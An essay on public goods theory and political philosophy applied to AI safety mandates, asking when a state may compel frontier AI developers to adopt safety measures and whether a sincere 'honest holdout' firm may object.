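# Public goods theory and mandatory AI safety measures: what the state should require and when developers may object

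## Public goods, free riders and honest holdouts

A public good is a benefit that is hard to withhold from anyone and that one person can use without leaving less for others. National defence is the standard example. An army that protects a city protects everyone who lives there, taxpayers or not, and a family that moves in does not reduce its neighbours' protection. Economists study such goods because markets tend to supply too little of them. The usual remedy is to make everyone pay, including people who never wanted the good, which is why philosophers took an interest.

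Both concerns now apply to artificial intelligence. Governments have begun to write mandates for AI developers, which are legal requirements that bind a company whether or not it agrees. Much of the attention is on frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. A mandated safety measure binds both companies that want the protection but would rather their rivals paid for it and companies that sincerely see no benefit in the measure. Economic theory explains quite well why a state might compel companies of the first kind, but it is much less useful for the second.

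### Where the theory comes from

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the theory its modern form in 1954, when he described goods that "all enjoy in common", so that one person's consumption leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists now call this non-rivalry. Five years later Richard Musgrave added non-excludability, which means that a supplier cannot readily shut out people who do not pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sorts goods by these two properties. Food is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. A film in a cinema is excludable but non-rival, since the cinema can turn people away but one viewer does not use up the film for another. Fish stocks are rival but non-excludable, since each catch leaves fewer fish and nobody can easily fence them off. Only goods that are both non-rival and non-excludable count as public, and changes in technology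 and law can move a good from one category to another. For example, anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast, but digital transmission lets a station shut out listeners who have not paid.

Public goods belong to a wider family of effects called externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on people who did not choose it. Factory smoke is a harmful externality, while a beekeeper's bees create a helpful one when they pollinate a neighbor's orchard. Every public good creates helpful externalities, because people who did not help pay for it still benefit. Harmful externalities matter at least as much for AI, since many of the people a dangerous model could injure are neither its makers nor its customers.

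A free rider is someone who wants a public good but leaves others to pay for it. Samuelson saw that each person also has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017) by claiming to want the good less than he really does. If a government set each citizen's bill by asking what the good was worth to them, the answers would be too low.

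Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that small groups supply shared goods more easily than large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* cites a similar observation by David Hume from the eighteenth century. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Frontier AI development is closer to the case of two neighbours, but it does not follow that the firms could manage without the state, as a small worked example shows.

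### Five developers and one measure

Suppose five developers can each spend $10 million on a safety measure, and each measure is worth $4 million to every firm that values it, including the firm that paid. A firm that pays while the others do not spends $10 million to get $4 million in benefits, so it loses $6 million. If all five value the measure and all pay, each gets $20 million in benefits from the five measures, a gain of $10 million after its own cost.

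Even so, each firm does better by staying out. When the other four pay, the fifth gains 10 if it joins them and 16 if it abstains. When nobody else pays, it loses 6 by joining and nothing by abstaining. The gap is always 6, because the 10 a firm spends produces only 4 of benefit for itself and 16 for its rivals. If all five firms reason this way, none takes the measure and each gains nothing, when each could have gained 10. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which the selfish choice is best for each player whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off when everyone makes it. It arises whenever a measure costs more than it is worth to the firm paying for it (here, 10 against 4) but less than it is worth to all the firms together (20).

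Group size matters mainly through its effect on how much a single member gains. If one developer stood to gain 12 from its own measure, it would spend the 10 on its own, and its rivals would benefit for free. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the polio vaccines as a real case. The United States alone stood to gain enough to justify the full cost of developing them, and the rest of the world then used them. Five developers are also a small group, but none of them would spend 10 alone to gain 4.

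Free riding is easy to confuse with the assurance problem, in which someone is willing to contribute but holds back for fear that others will not. In a modified version of the example, the measures work only if all five firms take them, in which case each firm receives 20, and otherwise each receives nothing. A firm that knew the other four would pay would also pay, since it would gain 10 by paying and nothing by refusing. But if it is unsure, puts the chance that any one rival will pay at 80 per cent, and treats the four decisions as independent, the chance that all four pay is about 41 per cent. The expected benefit of paying is then roughly 8, which is less than the cost of 10, so even a willing firm stays out. In *Public goods and government action*, Anomaly (2013) connects the two problems by observing that some people are tempted to free ride, and that others, who know this, decline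 to contribute because they doubt that enough people will join them.

A mandate solves both problems. If all five firms must pay, each gains 10, and a firm that held out only because it lacked assurance gets what it wanted all along. A contract that binds each signatory only if enough others sign can sometimes achieve the same result without the state. In *The Limits of Government* (1991), the philosopher David Schmidtz explains why this reasoning persuades so many people. Each person may not want the government to take his own money but still want it to take everybody's, because he wants what the money will buy.

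### The honest holdout

All of this assumes that every firm values the measure. Schmidtz objects that some people refuse to contribute because they sincerely expect no benefit, or expect harm, from the good. He calls them honest holdouts. Anomaly points out that economists call anything that can satisfy a desire a good, even if not everyone desires it, and gives the example of a public park, which is a nuisance to a neighbour with a pollen allergy. Economists have begun to model such cases formally. Ansink and Weikard (2025), in *Agreeing on public goods or bads*, study agreements over something that benefits some parties and harms others.

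Now suppose the fifth developer values the measure at 0. Under a mandate, all five pay. The other four still receive 20 each for the 10 they spend, so each gains 10. The fifth spends 10, receives nothing it values, and loses 10, so the total net gain is 40 − 10 = 30. If the state exempts the fifth firm and the other four pay, each of the four receives 16 for its 10 and gains 6. The fifth neither gains nor loses, so the total is 24. Judged by total net gain, the mandate is better.

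Four firms gain another 4 each, 16 altogether, and one firm loses 10, which leaves the extra 6. The total would be the same whoever bore the loss. If a larger total were enough to make the charge fair, it would also be fair to bill the fifth firm 10 towards a laboratory shared by its four rivals, provided they valued the contribution at 16. Economists have a stricter standard, the Pareto improvement, which makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Compared with no measures at all, the mandate met that standard when all five firms valued the measure, but it fails with one honest holdout. Schmidtz, quoted in the review *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, writes that pointing to efficiency "does not even begin to discharge the burden of proof" for coercing honest holdouts. Bieber and de Jongh (2023), in *Reconfiguring essential and discretionary public goods*,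 report that philosophers generally agree with economists that state coercion can be the more efficient way to supply a public good, but deny that efficiency is usually enough to justify coercion.

The four firms could compensate the holdout. If each paid it 2.5, the fifth firm would recover its 10, and the four would still gain 7.5 each instead of 6. Nobody would be worse off for the fifth firm's participation. But compensation rewards the false signals that Samuelson described. A firm that values the measures but says it does not would receive 20 of benefit at no net cost, twice what it would gain by telling the truth and paying its own costs.

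A simple exemption has the same weakness. An official cannot tell a free rider from an honest holdout, since both decline to pay and say the good is worth nothing to them. Klosko (1992), reviewing Schmidtz's book, asked what would stop a person who wants the good from pretending not to. In the example, a firm that pretends successfully gains 6, the difference between 16 and 10, and all five firms have the same reason to try. If the state believes all of them, it gets no safety measures, but if it believes none, it sometimes takes 10 from a firm that was telling the truth.

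Philosophers disagree about when a state may force a holdout to pay for a public good, but most begin by distinguishing two kinds. An essential public good is one that justice requires, typically because it meets basic needs or makes social cooperation possible. A discretionary public good is one that justice permits but does not require.

Schmidtz and his critics were not writing about AI, and their argument does not transfer directly to developers. The allergy sufferer's dislike of the park is a fact about her, but a developer that values a safety measure at 0 is often making a prediction, perhaps that the danger is remote or that the measure will not work, and that prediction can be wrong. If the developer is sincere, it is not a free rider, but the measure may still be useful.

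The other difference concerns people outside the five firms, whom the sums above leave out. If each measure a firm omits also exposes the public to an expected loss of 12, the fifth firm's refusal harms other people and is more than a decision not to buy something. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on free riding distinguishes contributions of resources, such as volunteering for an army, from constraints on one's own conduct, such as limiting pollution. States regularly impose such constraints, and Barrett notes that they usually pay an industry nothing when they order it to pollute less. Many AI safety measures are more like pollution limits than like a subscription to a park. This gives the state a stronger argument than the comparison of 30 with 24, but only if the harm is real, which a sincere developer may dispute.

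### When one refusal matters

In the example, each firm's measure adds the same amount to the benefit, but many public goods work differently. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett distinguishes goods whose level depends on the best single effort, the sum of all efforts, or the weakest effort, and he separately discusses cases in which countries gain by mutual restraint. His later book *Why Cooperate?* lists mutual restraint as a fourth type and coordination on a common standard as a fifth. AI Impacts (2016), a research blog, reproduced that list and made an early attempt to apply it to advanced AI. Barrett writes about countries, and the table below applies four of his types to the five developers, using invented numbers.

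As before, the fifth firm values the good at 0 and taking part costs 10. The middle columns show the benefit to each of the other four firms before subtracting its own costs. The last column shows how much the total for all five firms changes if the state compels the fifth to take part.

| Type of good | AI safety measure | Benefit if the fifth firm takes part | Benefit if it refuses | Change in the total from compelling it |
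|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best effort by one | Published safety research | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Sum of efforts | Incident data | 20 | 16 | +6 |
| Weakest link | Protection of dangerous models | 20 | 0 | +30 |
| Mutual restraint, fifth firm at the frontier | Slowing down | 20 | 0 | +30 |
| Mutual restraint, fifth firm far behind | Slowing down | 20 | 18 | −2 |

When research is published, one laboratory's discovery benefits everyone. If the best team has already found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a weaker team's attempt at the same problem adds nothing, and forcing the fifth firm to try wastes 10 units. That firm's refusal would matter only if it were the one that would have succeeded.

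Incident data, meaning reports of accidents and near misses, is more like the original example. Each firm's reports add to a common pool, and if one of five firms contributes nothing, the pool still has four-fifths of its value. This is a simplification because it treats each firm's reports as equally valuable, when the missing firm may be the only one to have seen a particular failure.

A weakest-link good is a public good whose level is set by the contributor who does least. Barrett's clearest case is the eradication of a disease, which a single country can prevent by letting the disease survive within its borders. One such refusal could have lost the benefits of the smallpox campaign, which cost about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. Protecting dangerous models against theft is also a weakest-link good if the five firms hold models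 of similar power, because a thief who cannot break into four of them will go to the fifth. Once the four understand this, they have no reason to keep paying for protection that the fifth undoes, and the total falls from 30 to 0. If the fifth firm's model is too weak to be worth stealing, its refusal does not undo the others' protection.

Firms supply the good of slowing down by holding back, and here a firm gains most from refusing when all the others comply. Suppose that slowing down costs each firm 10 in lost business, and that a frontier developer that keeps going also takes customers worth 3 from each of the other four, for a gain of 12. Those four have each given up 10 and lost 3 more without becoming any safer, so they will probably speed up again. A developer several years behind the leaders has no such effect, and forcing it to slow down costs slightly more than the others gain.

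Barrett's own example of mutual restraint is the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. Every country could gain from a complete ban and still prefer to be the one exception. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 it covered developing countries' extra costs of complying, because they had less to gain from the ban than rich countries did. Compensating these reluctant parties worked, but it was easier than paying self-declared holdouts among AI firms would be, because a company can fake an opinion much more easily than a country can fake poverty.

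The case for overriding a holdout therefore depends heavily on the measure and the firm, and also on how far the law reaches. Barrett stresses that states can tax and command their own citizens, while no institution has that power over states. If one of the five developers works abroad, the state can still collect four-fifths of the incident data under a national mandate, but a similar mandate for a weakest-link good might cost the four domestic firms 40 without protecting anyone.

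### AI safety as a global public good

The fullest attempt to apply the label to AI is *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that markets may supply too little AI safety because a company pays the whole cost of its precautions but cannot capture all of the benefit. They expect countries and research institutions to hold back for similar reasons. They also distinguish the inputs to safety work from the knowledge it produces. The computing power, money and specialists it uses are rival and excludable, like most inputs. The knowledge often behaves like a public good, although patents and secrecy can restrict it for a time.

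They also sort safety work by three of the four types in the table, leaving out mutual restraint. Shared standards for assessing safety need many contributors. Basic monitoring has to exist wherever developers build or deploy AI, since an unsafe project anywhere can endanger everyone. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system behaves as intended, needs only one successful effort. They sensibly advise matching the remedy to the problem, so that nobody wastes time on an international agreement when single firms can do the job, or on pressuring single firms when they can't. They recommend no particular policy and finish with a list of research questions.

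Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that if calling safety a public good makes it everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may escape the blame they deserve. Safety and capability are also hard to separate. Better tools for interpreting a model's inner workings help people oversee it and may help them build a stronger one. A duty to share safety advances could therefore spread dangerous abilities, and a company can present ordinary product development as safety work. Incident procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capability, so they are safer candidates for a common duty.

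Fairness between countries is another difficulty. Poorer countries did little to create the risk, and uniform safety rules may slow their development. Climate negotiators answered the same complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a duty but some owe more than others. Calling safety a public good might also reduce private spending on it, according to the paper, if companies expect to have to give away whatever they discover.

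Blomquist and colleagues argue that actors neglect safety mainly because they free ride or fear their competitors. They come closest to discussing the honest holdout when they describe governments that see safety requirements as a barrier to growth, or that worry more about a rival state's lead in AI than about AI itself. They do not ask what a state owes a developer that has looked at the same evidence and concluded that the measure is not worth having.

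## Loudspeakers and national defence: when philosophers allow a refusal to pay

Philosophers have long asked what a state may demand of citizens who do not want what it provides. Most of the debate starts from the principle of fairness, which holds that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of the work. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart formulated it in 1955, writing that people who restrict their liberty to follow the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, George Klosko (1987) gives the example of four neighbours who dig a well. A fifth who declined to help cannot fairly draw water from it.

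The well is an easy case because the fifth neighbour can refuse the water, but nobody can opt out of national defence. If benefits that people cannot avoid create the same duty as water from a well, the state may charge almost everyone for them, whether or not they agreed. Hart thought the principle explained why citizens should obey the law.

### Nozick's loudspeakers

The best-known attack on the principle is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Some residents of a neighbourhood find a public address system and post a list that gives each adult one day a year to entertain the others with records, news and funny stories. One resident sometimes opens his window to listen and enjoys it. After 138 days his turn comes, and he would rather not give up the day. Nozick thinks he does not have to, because he may have known all along that 364 days of other people's broadcasts were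 not worth giving up one day.

Nozick thinks the duty should at least be limited to people who gain more than they give, but he doesn't think this limit is enough to justify it. A resident who barely gains would owe the same full day as neighbours who love the broadcasts. Another might gain overall but want a different programme, with readings from the Talmud instead of philosophy, and taking his turn would make the current one harder to replace. Nozick also objects to charging for gifts. Someone who throws books into other people's houses may not then demand money for them, even from a person with nothing better to buy, and a group has no more right to do this than an individual.

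Nozick's argument also concerns the state, which he held has only the powers that individuals have transferred to it. If the principle of fairness were sound, and people could enforce the contributions they were owed, a group could gain power over outsiders simply by doing them a favour. A state could then arise without everyone's consent. Nozick concluded that no version of the principle can make consent unnecessary.

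John Rawls, who named the principle, moved in a similar direction. In 1964 he based the duty to obey the law on it, but by *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he had decided that benefits bind only people who voluntarily accept them, which most citizens never do. In a remark from the same book that Bieber and de Jongh quote, Rawls says that a state has no more justification for making some citizens pay for "unwanted benefits that others desire" than for making them cover other people's private expenses. He was discussing goods that justice does not require, for which he proposed a rule of unanimous agreement, so the remark gives no general right to refuse taxes.

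Even for those goods, the remark is open to dispute. Alan Patten, in *Public Good Fairness*, argues that leaving them to voluntary schemes is biased against people whose idea of a good life depends on collective action. A person who wants to live among public monuments needs other people's cooperation far more than one who wants to collect stamps. Patten concludes that fairness sometimes gives the state good reason to fund a discretionary good from general taxation, even if not everyone values it.

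### Klosko's three conditions

Klosko noticed that all of Nozick's examples involve goods of little value, such as loudspeakers or a freshly swept street, which people can live well without. He argued that people can have a duty to contribute to an indispensable good even if nobody asked for it, and he set out three conditions for that duty.

Klosko requires that a good's benefits exceed its burdens by an obvious margin, both for the community as a whole and for its typical member. In 1836 a much larger Mexican army surrounded the Texan defenders of the Alamo. The defenders were fighting for their lives and freedom, but they had so little chance of success that Klosko thinks the group could not oblige a dissenter to stay. He adds that their commander let anyone leave who wanted to. In a campaign that is worthwhile overall, however, a soldier may have to accept a mission on which he will lose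 more than he gains, if his commanders choose the men fairly.

The good must also be what Klosko calls presumptively beneficial, meaning so necessary to a minimally decent life that we can presume everyone wants it. He lists only physical security, protection from a hostile environment and the satisfaction of basic bodily needs. Finally, the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. (How to share costs among firms of very different sizes is a separate problem, which arises later with small developers.) The people who run the scheme bear the burden of proof on all three points, because the person they want to charge never asked to join.

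Klosko tests these conditions on a small territory whose neighbours have announced that they will massacre its inhabitants. The inhabitants introduce compulsory military service. One man would prefer to go about his business, and enough others serve to keep him safe. Klosko thinks that this man clearly has a duty to serve, although he did nothing to join the scheme. He reaches the same conclusion about limits on driving in a city where the air is becoming hard to breathe, and about water restrictions during a drought that threatens everyone's livelihood. The loudspeakers do not meet the conditions because nobody needs them for an acceptable life. This would be so even if every resident gained more from the broadcasts than he lost by giving up a day to work on them.

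In later work Klosko softened the contrast. Koltonski (2016), in *The Principle of Fairness, Political Duties, and the Benefit Proviso Mistake*, reports that Klosko's 1992 book says a regular listener ought to contribute something to the loudspeakers but may judge how much. Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, takes a similar view of American public radio. His local station asks listeners for $10 a month, but their tastes differ so widely that it cannot show that each of them gets $10 worth of value, and they could live without it if it closed. A state that provides defence may demand a particular contribution, because it can be confident that nearly everyone gains more than he pays and because the collapse of defence would be a catastrophe. Klosko imagines an 18-year-old who owes two years of military service and offers to make documentaries about the army instead. He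 would turn her down, partly because people tend to overrate their own efforts and partly because everyone else could claim the same freedom.

Koltonski objects that Klosko explains only how outsiders can be sure that a person benefits from defence, whereas Nozick doubted that benefiting creates a duty at all. Koltonski would base the duty on reliance instead. A person owes a share when she counts on the scheme in pursuing her own plans, whether or not she benefits overall. On this view, a resident should take a turn at the microphone if she arranges her evenings around the broadcasts, but need not if she just happens to overhear them.

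### Refusing what one cannot avoid

In *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* (2014), Klosko asks whether a citizen is released from paying for national defence if he tells the authorities that he does not want it and will not pay. He begins with a good that people can turn down. Beth will die without a kidney transplant. A group whose members have all agreed to donate organs to one another offers her a kidney, and she refuses it. She owes the group nothing, even if her refusal is irrational. If the group's doctors then sedate her and operate anyway, she still owes nothing, although she has received something of enormous value. By the same reasoning, a citizen who has refused defence would seem to owe nothing either.

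Klosko's reply depends on one more version of the story. This time Beth wants the kidney, but she knows that the doctors will operate whatever she says, so she refuses in order to get it without joining the group. In this version she does owe a contribution. Refusing a kidney normally means going without it, so a refusal is good evidence that the patient doesn't want it. Someone who refuses national defence loses no protection, because the army goes on defending him anyway. Klosko concludes that someone who rejects an indispensable public good must not only announce his refusal but also be sincere and able to support it with reasonable arguments.

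To check for sincerity, Klosko proposes an "alternative test" of how the person would cope if refusing the good meant losing it. A man who says he can replace the American armed forces with his own pistol fails. Klosko treats failure as strong evidence of insincerity, though passing does not prove sincerity.

An objector also needs reasonable arguments, because people can come to believe what suits them. Klosko's example is the denial that human activity changes the climate, which he finds mostly among opponents of government regulation and people with ties to the energy industry. Many of them are sincere, but their belief conflicts with almost all expert opinion and would free them from a burden, so he argues that they still have a duty to help. He does see plenty of room for legitimate dispute over how to respond to climate change. Taylor (2021), in *Political Obligations and Public Goods*,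 similarly holds that an objection to a public good carries no moral weight if it is insincere, irrational or ill-informed.

This is a reasonable way to deal with a belief that nearly every expert rejects. It helps much less where experts disagree, because an official who calls a dissenter's view unreasonable may then only be taking a side.

### From armies to parks

Klosko's conditions alone would justify only a very small state. Citizens would have to pay for the army and the courts but not for parks or road repair. Klosko regarded this as a defect. He argued in the 1987 article, and again in a 1990 paper on discretionary public goods, that a scheme that supplies indispensable goods may also oblige its members to contribute to discretionary ones.

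Klosko first rejects an easier solution, which is to bundle so many discretionary goods that the package becomes indispensable. He says that if it is wrong to make a person pay for one thing she can do without, it is tyrannical to make her pay for ten. His own argument starts from a citizen who already owes the state support because it defends her. If she objects when the state adds a park, she is a member asking to be released rather than an outsider being recruited. She has grounds for release only if she now pays more for the state's services as a whole than they are worth to her, or if the arrangement as a whole has become unfair. The state had to justify its original demand for support, but the citizen has to show that the park has brought about one of these conditions.

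Suppose defence is worth 100 to a citizen and costs her 30, while the park is worth nothing to her and costs her 5. She was 70 ahead before the park and is 65 ahead after it, so on this argument she must pay for both. But she would still be ahead if the park cost her 60. Comparing total benefit with total cost therefore hardly limits what the state may add, and nearly all the limits must come from the requirement of fairness. Klosko says that the state must choose discretionary goods by a fair procedure, and that it can most easily defend those that are clearly in everyone's interest. His objection to the package of ten also seems to apply to his own proposal, because the citizen can do without the park whoever supplies it.

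Taylor judges that Klosko's attempts to extend the duty either justify few additional contributions or run into new objections, citing a 1994 critique by the legal philosopher Leslie Green. Others would drop the requirement that a good be indispensable. Jonathan Wolff holds that a person can owe a contribution whenever she gains on balance by her own standards. Klosko answers that a government cannot know who gains from a discretionary good. Taylor thinks it sometimes can, as with protection against terrorism beyond the level that ordinary life requires. If the measures are unobtrusive and cheap for each person, probably everyone gains. He adds that people who have thought clearly and still prefer to go without every discretionary good might receive exemptions.

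Klosko's argument relies on the difficulty of separating the cost of the park from the rest of a tax bill, but he concedes that some burdens are easy to separate, such as an order to sweep a particular street. He was not writing about AI, but this exception matters there because an order to commission a safety audit is easy to separate in the same way. A state that imposed a pointless audit on a developer could not defend it very well by pointing out that the developer also benefits from the police and the courts.

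### Goods that justice requires

David Miller and Isaac Taylor (2018) instead ask which goods a just state has to secure. Bieber and de Jongh report that Miller and Taylor give three grounds on which justice requires a good. The first is that people could not cooperate at all without it, as with law and order. The second is that it keeps people's fair shares from losing their value. Zoning, for example, limits the harm that landowners can do to their neighbours' property by restricting how they use their land. The third is that the good meets basic needs, as a supply of drinking water does. A good that qualifies on any of these grounds is essential, and every other public good is discretionary.

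The philosopher Chiara Cordelli contrasts national defence with fireworks to show why economics cannot determine when people may refuse to pay for a public good. Both are public goods, so the economic case for compulsory payment is the same. But Cordelli denies that a government may force people to help produce fireworks merely because others would enjoy them.

An honest holdout has a weaker case under this approach than under the principle of fairness. Under fairness, a person who gains nothing from a scheme can say that she has no benefit to repay. But if justice requires the good, she owes her contribution to the people who need it, even if she doesn't need it herself. A. John Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green have all argued that Klosko's examples really rest on a duty of this kind. Klosko (2020), in *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, replies with the case of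 Anne, whom a community's army protects, and Ben, who lives outside the protected area. If neither contributes, Anne is more to blame. A general duty to provide defence for others would apply equally to both, so Klosko thinks that her greater blame must come from failing to repay a benefit.

Klosko also points out that duties to help others usually lapse when helping requires a great sacrifice. A passer-by must rescue a man from a swimming pool even if it ruins her shoes, but nobody has to enter a burning building that is about to collapse. Military service can require a person to risk her life, and Klosko doubts that a duty to help others could justify this without a further argument. He thinks reciprocity can justify it, because the other members of the scheme bear the same risk for her. An appeal to justice can therefore support obligations for people who gain nothing, but it is harder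 to justify heavy burdens this way.

### The pacifist

A committed pacifist is a hard case for all these positions. She knows what an army does, has considered what might happen without one, and still does not want one. Bieber and de Jongh cite pacifists as evidence that a holdout can be honest, rational and well informed. They add that pacifism may be part of a person's whole idea of a good life, so a theory of justice cannot dismiss it as a mere taste.

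Nozick's argument would excuse the pacifist because she never consented, but it would equally excuse a neighbour who only wants to save money. Rawls's remark seems to describe her exactly, since defence is a benefit that others want and she does not, but it does not help her if justice requires defence. Justice probably does require it on Miller and Taylor's grounds, because whatever she thinks of armies, other citizens need security in a way that they do not need a fireworks display. She would probably owe a share on Koltonski's test too. He thinks that almost nobody can avoid relying on defence, and a pacifist who opens a shop in a country because it is safe relies on its army in his sense, however much she deplores it.

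Klosko takes the pacifist most seriously. In 1987 he held that a conscientious objector has the same duty to serve as everyone else, though a conflicting moral claim may override it. In 2014 he allowed that such a person may have no duty to serve. A sincere pacifist can pass the alternative test, since she would accept an invasion sooner than fight. Klosko does not ask her to prove that pacifism is correct, because facts cannot refute religious and basic moral convictions as they can claims about the climate. He asks whether her conviction is clearly connected to the duty she refuses and how deeply she holds it. He judges depth by a standard from *United States v. Seeger*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about conscientious objection, under which the belief must fill the place in her life that belief in God fills for others. He calls the standard exacting and expects officials to find it hard to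 apply. A pacifist who meets it would still owe her share of the cost of courts, clean air and public health.

Unlike Nozick's argument or Miller and Taylor's, this treatment separates the pacifist both from the citizen who is hiding a wish to save money and from the one who has talked himself into a convenient error. However, it requires an official inquiry into her conscience. Bieber and de Jongh point out that if the state cannot tell pacifists from pretenders and refuses to exempt anyone, real pacifists carry an unfair burden. Even if the state exempted her from service or reduced her tax, an army would still fight on her behalf. Bieber and de Jongh also doubt that defence is simply an essential good, an argument that needs its own section.

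### Can a company refuse as a pacifist does?

None of these philosophers asks whether an AI developer could make the pacifist's claim, so the answers here extend their arguments to that case.

Klosko presumes that everyone wants certain goods because a decent human life is impossible without them. A company does not live a human life, so this gives no reason to presume that it wants anything. A state that relies on the principle of fairness would need another way to show that the company owes something. Koltonski's idea of reliance may provide one. In his example, neighbours put on weekly concerts. Muller, who owns a small bioscience firm, invites job candidates to dinner on concert nights because the friendly atmosphere helps her recruit them. Baltazar hears the same music on the walk he takes every evening anyway. Koltonski thinks Muller owes a contribution and Baltazar does not. A developer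 that sells AI systems to hospitals may similarly depend on public trust, which its rivals' precautions help to maintain. If its plans do not depend on that trust, this argument does not apply to it.

Miller and Taylor's grounds for compulsory payment can apply even when the payer does not benefit. A state may tax a software company to pay for drinking water that the company does not use. To justify an AI safety measure in the same way, the state would have to show that the measure protects people's basic needs or the conditions in which they cooperate. That is easier to show for security against the theft of a dangerous model than for a new reporting form.

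A company's lack of human needs also weakens any appeal it makes to conscience. Klosko allows for the pacifist's objection because some beliefs are so central to people's identities that they have a strong interest in living by them. A company's founders and staff can hold such convictions, but the company itself has only a mission statement, which its directors can rewrite. An employee can refuse a task or resign, which protects her conscience without exempting the company. The closest parallel to the pacifist would be a firm founded on religious principles that refused to build weapons. Most developers who object to safety rules are making predictions about risk, and Klosko would require reasonable support for those predictions.

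Klosko would also be suspicious of a developer's doubts about the danger, since the developer saves money if it can believe that its models are safe. But these doubts differ from climate change denial, because experts disagree far more about the size of the risks from AI. A developer that accepts the danger but doubts a particular remedy has the kind of policy disagreement that Klosko considers legitimate, though he does not think this earns it an exemption. He argues that citizens should settle such disputes democratically and then follow the result, unless it is egregiously unfair or incompetent.

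Klosko describes how the American government directed industry during the Second World War. Carmakers built about 3 million cars in 1941 and only 139 more during the rest of the war, because their factories had switched to military production. He uses the example to show that large public goods need central direction, and he does not discuss whether a carmaker could have objected. But his argument rests on the value of defence to citizens, so it would not change if one manufacturer had sincerely believed that building tanks was wasteful.

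Even Nozick gives a developer less support than it might hope for. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* allows people to forbid an activity that might injure them if they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages relative to the normal situation. A person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive deserves compensation, because driving is an ordinary part of almost everyone's life. If a manufacturer is forbidden to use an unusually dangerous process but has other profitable ways to work, he deserves none. Nozick thinks the answer might differ if the process were the manufacturer's only possible living.

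A developer that has to pay for research its rivals want could therefore compare itself to the resident in the loudspeaker example. A developer forbidden to release a model likely to injure outsiders is closer to the manufacturer, so it cannot use the loudspeaker example to object. Nozick admits, however, that he has not worked out the details of his principle.

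## City parks and armies: why the same good can be both essential and discretionary

Miller and Taylor's definitions suggest that a government could deal with honest holdouts by listing which public goods justice requires and which are optional, then hearing objections only to the optional ones. Bieber and de Jongh argue that nobody can write such lists, because a good's status depends on the society, on what else the state supplies, and on how much of the good there is.

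Philosophers usually class a city park as discretionary because it serves people who enjoy parks, and a hermit can reasonably complain about paying for it. During the Covid lockdowns, the same parks met a basic need in crowded cities. They gave people somewhere to exercise, talk and play with their children, and many relied on them to stay physically and mentally well.

When Bieber and de Jongh say that a state must provide a good, they mean only that it must make sure the good exists. A charity, a regulated industry or a public agency might supply it. Their arguments therefore apply to legal mandates as well as to goods that a government buys with taxes.

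### Internet access, wells and beaches

In the early 1990s few people had internet access, even in rich countries, and hardly anyone needed it. By the early 2020s people could not participate fully in most societies without it, so it had arguably become a basic need. A government that ignored internet access in 1992 did nothing wrong, but justice might require a government to secure it now.

Existing injustices can also turn a discretionary good into an essential one. A public health service is optional while everyone can afford critical healthcare on the market, but justice may require one if inequality grows until some people cannot pay. Bieber and de Jongh also discuss country clubs that exclude people because of their race or gender. More money would not get the excluded people in, and forcing the clubs to admit them by law would conflict with the members' freedom of association. Public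 beaches, parks and sports facilities may then be the most workable remedy, so justice can require them in that society even if they would be optional in a fairer one.

Bieber and de Jongh accept that this argument weakens the case for the lists only a little. A government could still write them for its own country and revise them every few years. Their next argument is harder to accommodate because it concerns the other goods that the state supplies.

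Miller and Taylor ask whether justice requires a national water company only if nothing else would give everyone drinking water, or also if other ways would work but less efficiently. Bieber and de Jongh reply that the answer to either version depends on the state's other policies. For example, private wells may be good enough if the state subsidises courses in well-digging and tests water quality for free.

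A public garden in a city is optional if there are already plenty of public beaches and nature parks, but it may be essential if there are none. Free maps, rubbish collection and a shuttle bus from the city might make a nature park the most efficient way to provide access to green space, although justice doesn't require them. People need an adequate set of goods, and usually several different sets would do. Oddly, this means a good can become optional just because the state happened to supply a substitute first.

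### How large an army?

Bieber and de Jongh call their last argument the problem of specification. A good may be essential in general while people can still dispute its particular form, amount or level of risk. Their example is national defence, which few people would deny is essential in general.

People tend to stop agreeing when the government has to choose a form of defence. It might build up its armed forces and join an alliance, declare armed neutrality, or disarm and rely on diplomacy. If diplomacy can prevent wars, it is not obvious that the army is essential while the foreign ministry's cultural exchanges are optional.

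It is just as hard to settle how much military spending is essential. Bieber and de Jongh mention NATO's norm of spending at least 2 per cent of GDP on the armed forces, but it would be arbitrary to call everything up to that line essential and everything above it optional. If a government tried to separate the two by charging extra to people who enjoy military parades, those people could answer that parades also train the troops.

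No supply is completely reliable, so a government also has to decide how much risk to accept. During the pandemic, hospitals ran short of intensive-care beds and protective equipment, and countries with larger reserves coped better. Governments face the same problem with ammunition, medicine and emergency food. Removing all risk would cost far too much, and at some point further reserves become optional, but that point is very hard to identify. Machiavelli admired German cities that always stored a year's supply of food, drink and fuel, though Bieber and de Jongh remark that not everyone shares his assessment of the danger.

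How a government provides a good can even create new holdouts. A citizen who accepts that her country needs security may still object to paying for nuclear weapons because she thinks they make the world less just.

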